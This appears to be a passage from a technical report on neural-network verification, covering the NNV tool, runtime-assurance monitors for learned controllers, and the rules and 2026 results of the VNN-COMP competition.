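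For a linear plant, star sets can preserve the link between states and commands by describing both with the same adjustable weights. Tran, Johnson, Koutsoukos and others developed this approach in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019) and applied it to an emergency braking system whose controller had learned by trial and error. They report that the approach eliminated the explosive growth in over-approximation that affected the lab's older method based on polyhedra.

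In exact analysis, the number of sets can still grow with every cycle. The network can split one star into several, the analysis has to run each piece through the plant model separately, and in the next cycle the network can split every piece again. The approximate method wraps all the pieces in one box after each cycle, which saves a lot of time but loses precision.

With a linear model of the cars, the approximate method proved the cruise controller safe when the car ahead started at 27 to 30 metres per second. At starting speeds between 24 and 27, NNV found violations, in which the gap became shorter than the rule allows but the cars did not necessarily crash. Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term, which made the model nonlinear. With this model, the controller broke the rule in all six speed ranges they tested, including the three that had been safe.

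The researchers had trained the network on the linear model, and they warn that controllers trained in simulation may therefore fail on real machines. The proofs for 27 to 30 metres per second also covered only the linear model, so they may not hold on a real machine either.

In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved a cruise-control system of this kind safe with each of three plant models, two of which were neural ODEs trained on simulation data. The different outcome may come from different starting speeds or braking. Verification took 0.86 seconds with the linear neural ODE and 999 seconds with the nonlinear one.

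### Checking a controller while it runs

Runtime assurance avoids some of these difficulties by checking a machine during operation, from its current state. The lab uses a design called the simplex architecture, in which a monitor can switch from an untrusted main controller to a simpler safety controller. The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Using the safety controller all the time might be safe, but the machine would perform its task badly.

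In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2014), Bak, Johnson, Marco Caccamo and Lui Sha based this decision on reachable sets computed while the machine runs. They extended the work in 2016. Their algorithm represents the possible states as a box and moves each side forward in short time steps, according to the fastest motion possible there. It begins with coarse steps, then halves them and repeats the calculation for as long as time allows. Every completed pass gives a valid over-approximation, so the algorithm can stop at a deadline with a usable result. Boxes are quick to compute and accurate enough over short periods, though imprecise over long ones.

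Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used this algorithm on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Twenty times a second, the monitor takes the main controller's latest command, assumes it will stay the same for one second, and has 25 milliseconds to compute everywhere the car could go. If this set touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the safety controller takes over. The main controller regains control only after the commands it proposes have been safe for 1.5 seconds. Because the monitor analyzes the effects of commands rather than the controller itself, the size of a controller's neural network doesn't affect the analysis.

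Musau and colleagues tested three controllers in simulation, at three speeds, with different numbers of cars and with or without obstacles. They ran each setting five times for a minute. Their percentages correspond to these totals:

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network using a camera | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
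| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The paper states that collisions fell for both controllers that still had any, but they rose for the gap follower. All ten of its collisions happened at the lowest speed with the smaller number of cars, where it had none without the monitor.

The safety controller was a slower, more cautious version of the gap follower, and Musau and colleagues had not verified it. The reachable set can show that a command from the main controller is dangerous, but this doesn't guarantee that the safety controller will avoid a crash after taking over. In later tests, they eliminated collisions by making the monitor look much further ahead, but the safety controller then drove far more of the time.

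Uncertainty about the car has a similar effect. With exact values for the car's acceleration and motor constants, the neural network stayed in control 80% of the time. When the monitor had to allow for 30% errors in these values, its reachable sets grew about eightfold and the network was in control 45% of the time. Johnson later worked with Nicholas Potteiger and Xenofon Koutsoukos on a 2025 study of real-time reachability for autonomous navigation.

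### Do agents come to depend on the monitor?

Engineers can also use a monitor while an agent is still learning, so that the agent doesn't damage anything by trial and error. But the agent may learn to rely on being corrected. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues investigated this with Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, using different learning algorithms, monitors and rewards. They then tested each agent with the monitor on and off. If an agent performed much worse with the monitor off, it had become dependent on the monitor.

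These are the results for one learning algorithm, PPO, and one type of monitor, which simulates the backup controller to see whether it could still keep the system safe:

| Task | Penalty when the monitor steps in | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
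| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning agents trained with run time assurance, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, sometimes become dependent on it. Even among agents trained with the same configuration, dependence varied with the random seed. Penalizing agents when run time assurance intervened made dependence less likely but didn't always prevent it.

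A monitor with a safe region worked out in advance gave better results. In 2D docking, agents trained with this monitor and no penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But success only means docking gently enough at the end. With the monitor off, these agents broke a safety limit in about 155 of the 230 time steps in an average run. Agents trained with a penalty broke one about once per run.

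Across all the experiments, the agents that performed well most consistently were trained without a monitor and with a penalty for breaking safety limits. Hamilton and colleagues therefore consider a good reward more important for training than a monitor. Their evidence covers only three simple simulated tasks. Agents trained with the second learning algorithm, SAC, rarely docked, partly because the reward values had been chosen for PPO.

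*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a larger role for the monitor in experiments with agents that also chose how long to wait between control actions. Without the monitor and its penalty, the average wait on a cart-and-pole task fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, and the reward alone did not make up the difference. The monitor in that design stays on after training, so an agent may depend on it without causing a problem unless someone turns it off.

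## Results under shared rules: VNN-COMP, VNN-LIB and ARCH-COMP

VNN-COMP gives NNV and competing tools the same problems, most of them chosen by people outside the lab. According to VNN-COMP's website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop. Johnson sent the first call for participants on 28 February 2020 through vnn-list, the field's mailing list.

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2020 edition as a friendly competition with no winner. Eight teams ran their own tools on their own computers, which had between 4 and 40 processors, so the running times weren't fairly comparable. In 2021 the organisers began running every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*).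 When tools contradicted each other that year, the organisers treated the majority answer as correct. This is a poor way to settle a mathematical question, and since 2022 a tool that reports a violation has had to supply an input that demonstrates it.

Johnson and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University are the general chairs. Ben Wooding, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, handles publicity and sent out the 2026 call (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

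### The 2026 rules

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out the current rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving a property or finding a violation. It gets no points for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

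One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 right ones. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones. Its total of −3,270 counted as zero.

The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion. All benchmarks count equally, however many instances they have. If the best tool solves every instance, another tool gains 8.3 points for each instance it solves in a benchmark of 12, but less than 0.1 for each of the 1,080 sentence-classifier instances.

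Entrants vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the entrants go into the regular track, and any others with at least one vote go into the extended track. The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones.

### Organisers who also compete

Johnson's and Bak's labs each entered two tools in 2026. Other organisers work on CORA and NeuralSAT, so Vanderbilt is not the only institution with a conflict of interest.

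The rules require entrants to choose their settings before they see the final test instances, which are randomly generated for many benchmarks. All the main machines cost about the same to rent. The organisers publish the results and scoring scripts, so anyone can recompute the ranking. In 2026 they also released the software that runs the competition.

Entrants can propose benchmarks, vote on them and tune their tools to each one. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021, proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. None of the benchmarks with a named proposer came from Vanderbilt. The published rules have no provision for organisers to stand aside from decisions that affect their own tools.

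Some sponsors also have a stake in the competition. SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing in 2026, and NNV and CORA both need MathWorks' MATLAB. CEA-List, the French institute that develops PyRAT, paid in 2024 and shared the cost with MathWorks in 2025. The Lu Jin Family Foundation paid in 2022 (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*).

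### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools competed. These are the top eight in the regular track, which had 3,373 instances:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
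| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |

NNV settled 59% of the instances, while the winner settled 94%. Bright settled slightly more than NNV but attempted only 11 benchmarks. The scoring favors tools that handle many kinds of network.

NNV's results varied widely by benchmark. It settled every instance in two benchmarks and 177 of the 186 in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. It scored nothing on five others, including VGG16, the image classifier on which the lab demonstrated its method in 2020. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties. In the extended track, NNV came fourth and n2v fifth.

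### Why bound propagation wins

α,β-CROWN, whose current team is at the University of Illinois, uses bound propagation. It replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one above the function and one below, and so obtains a linear bound on the network's output. This takes mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1 without making the bound invalid, so the tool adjusts the slopes to tighten the bound.

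If the bound is still too loose, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into two cases, usually by fixing one neuron as positive or negative, and computes a new bound for each. It drops any case it has proved and splits the rest again.

The small network used earlier to explain star sets shows how this works. Its output is y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 0.6. The upper line for the first neuron is 0.75(x + 1), and the lower line for the second is ax, where a is the adjustable slope. Together they give

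y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − ax.

With a = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1.5. The best choice, a = 0.75, makes it 0.75 for every x. The approximate star gives the same bound, which doesn't prove the property.

A single split at x = 0 proves the property. If x is at least zero, both neurons are positive and y is exactly 0.5. If x is at most zero, the second neuron outputs zero and the first neuron's upper line becomes 0.5(x + 1), which is at most 0.5.

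Verifying a large network may require checking thousands of cases, and a graphics processor can check many at once. NNV's star methods instead solve linear programs on ordinary processors. Its exact method also computes the whole reachable set, which is more than a yes-or-no question requires. Only NNV's probabilistic mode uses a graphics processor.

Graphics processors are only part of the explanation, though. In 2024, PyRAT and Marabou came second and third on ordinary processors, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The tool nnenum, which uses star sets as NNV does, came fourth.

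### Vibecheck and n2v

Doug Wehbe and Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including star sets and adjustable slopes, with its own branch-and-bound program for graphics processors. It scored almost twice as much as NNV, which the lab has been developing since 2018. Wehbe and Bak could draw on years of published methods and public benchmarks, but their result suggests that turning such methods into a fast tool now takes far less work than it once did.

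The lab's other entry, n2v, is an open-source Python successor to NNV. It works directly with PyTorch, which many researchers use to build networks, and doesn't need a MATLAB licence. It offers exact and approximate star sets, two simpler kinds of set and a probabilistic mode.

In its first year, n2v found more violations than NNV (1,045 against 963) but proved far fewer properties (632 against 1,028). It probably found more violations because of how it searches. NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs, while n2v uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to a violation. On CIFAR100, a benchmark of image classifiers, n2v found 32 violations and NNV found 12, but n2v proved no properties, while NNV reported 93 as proved.

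### Earlier years and probabilistic answers

NNV was not among the eleven tools in the 2022 VNN-COMP results. In 2023 it came sixth of seven, ahead of a tool that could handle only one benchmark. The lab used the same approach for every property that year, without tuning, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). Since 2024 the lab has tailored NNV to each benchmark. In 2024 NNV came fifth of eight with 44% of the winner's score, but it might have placed lower if two other tools had not lost points for correct answers in the wrong format.

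NNV was fifth again in 2025, with 51% of the winner's score, but this result depended on one doubtful benchmark, CIFAR100. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists NNV as proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR100 properties and α,β-CROWN as finding violations of 29. These add up to 219, so at least 19 properties were counted as both proved and violated.

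In the main ranking, both tools received points for these contradictory answers, and NNV scored 100 on the CIFAR100 benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues give a second ranking, which accepts counterexamples that miss a violation by up to a millionth. In that ranking, 19 of NNV's answers count as wrong, its CIFAR100 score falls to zero, and it drops to sixth place overall.

NNV's probabilistic mode may have produced these answers. That mode can pass a property even if a few allowed inputs violate it, and NNV reported far more proofs on this benchmark than α,β-CROWN's 100. NNV also reported proving 71 of 72 properties on a benchmark for YOLO, an object detector, and Tumlin and colleagues later used the probabilistic mode on a YOLO benchmark of the same size. The 2025 results don't identify the method behind each answer, so this is an inference.

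The 2026 rules have no separate category for probabilistic answers either. A tool that answers that a property holds gets 10 points, whether it has a proof or only 99.9% confidence, unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, a tool based on sampling, also benefits. It scored 100 on two benchmarks, although its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound.

### VNN-LIB

All the tools read specifications in a shared format, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 is a small part of SMT-LIB, an older language for logical problems. For the network in the example above, a specification could look like this:

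```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.8))
```

The first two lines declare the input and the output, and the next two limit the input. The last line describes a violation rather than the desired behaviour, so the verifier must check whether any x between −1 and 1 makes y at least 0.8. No such x exists, so the correct answer is "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, and the property y < 0.8 holds. If the last number were 0.4, the answer would be "sat", with x = 0 as a counterexample because it gives y = 0.5.

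Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs accepted slightly different syntax. It also couldn't express conditions that involve arithmetic on both the input and the output, such as y ≤ 2x + 1. The LinearizeNN benchmark therefore used a modified network, with an added connection that copied the inputs to the output and an added layer that did the arithmetic. Another team built sines and cosines into a network for the same reason.

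Properties that compare two runs of a network were also not supported. For example, a network that estimates the number of results from a database search should never give a lower estimate for a broader search. Checking this requires comparing the network's outputs on two related inputs.

VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and strict data types, allows nonlinear operations, and lets one specification refer to several networks. Ann Roy, Allen Antony, Andrea Gimelli and Matthew Daggitt wrote the paper that describes it, and Daggitt announced the release on vnn-list in December 2025. Johnson did not co-write that paper, but he, Daggitt and nine others had written an earlier one about the limits of version 1.0. The competition Johnson helps to run also gives developers a strong reason to adopt the format.

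In 2026, every regular benchmark came in both versions, and four extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0. NNV scored on two of the four and n2v on one. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year, so both tools will need to support it well.

### Wrong answers as evidence

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but a report that a property holds comes with no similar check. NNV's clean record in 2026 therefore means that nobody produced a valid counterexample to its claims, which doesn't prove that they are all true.

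SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, makes false claims easier to catch because it contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the benchmark's 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck gave none and came first. NNV settled no instances, so the benchmark provides no evidence about its soundness. n2v found 14 violations but did not prove any properties.

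For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, so that half of the properties hold and half fail. NNV and n2v each found all 50 violations but proved none of the 50 properties that hold.

By contrast, the benchmark for vision transformers may not expose unsound tools, its designers warn, because they removed properties for which they could find counterexamples. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Nobody refuted ACT's results, so it scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored 61.5.

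In 2026 the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Computers round numbers differently, so an input that only just breaks a property on one machine may not break it on another. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, but this could make a true property count as false. Under the new rule, the input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample counts and can show that another tool is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools. In borderline cases, two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points.

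In the longer term, the organisers want tools to supply a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds. A small, separate program could then confirm the answer without relying on the verifier's code. This would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which an AI system largely wrote. It would also end the equal treatment of proofs and probabilistic answers, because probabilistic answers have no such proof.

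### The size and kind of networks

The benchmark networks range from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG16, a design from 2014. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 each. Difficulty depends on the specification as well as the network's size. For example, some VGG16 properties let only one pixel change.

The benchmarks include no large language models, which have billions of parameters. The vision transformers also use attention, but they have at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters and receive sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of numbers, so the proofs cover only the classifier.

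The organisers' overview of network types also omits graph networks, recurrent networks and neural ODEs. NNV supports all three, so its VNN-COMP score excludes much of the lab's work.

### ARCH-COMP

VNN-COMP mostly covers what a network can output for a set of inputs. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verifiers of continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural network control systems, in which a network controls a physical system over time. Johnson's group has helped organise this category since 2019 and has entered NNV in it.

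The category compares tools without declaring an overall winner, so NNV has no ranking there comparable to its fifth place in VNN-COMP. The abstract of the 2026 category report lists four tools, and NNV does not appear to be among them. VNN-COMP has moved slightly closer to this kind of problem with a new extended benchmark based on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 of the benchmark's instances, n2v settled 39, and NNV settled 19.
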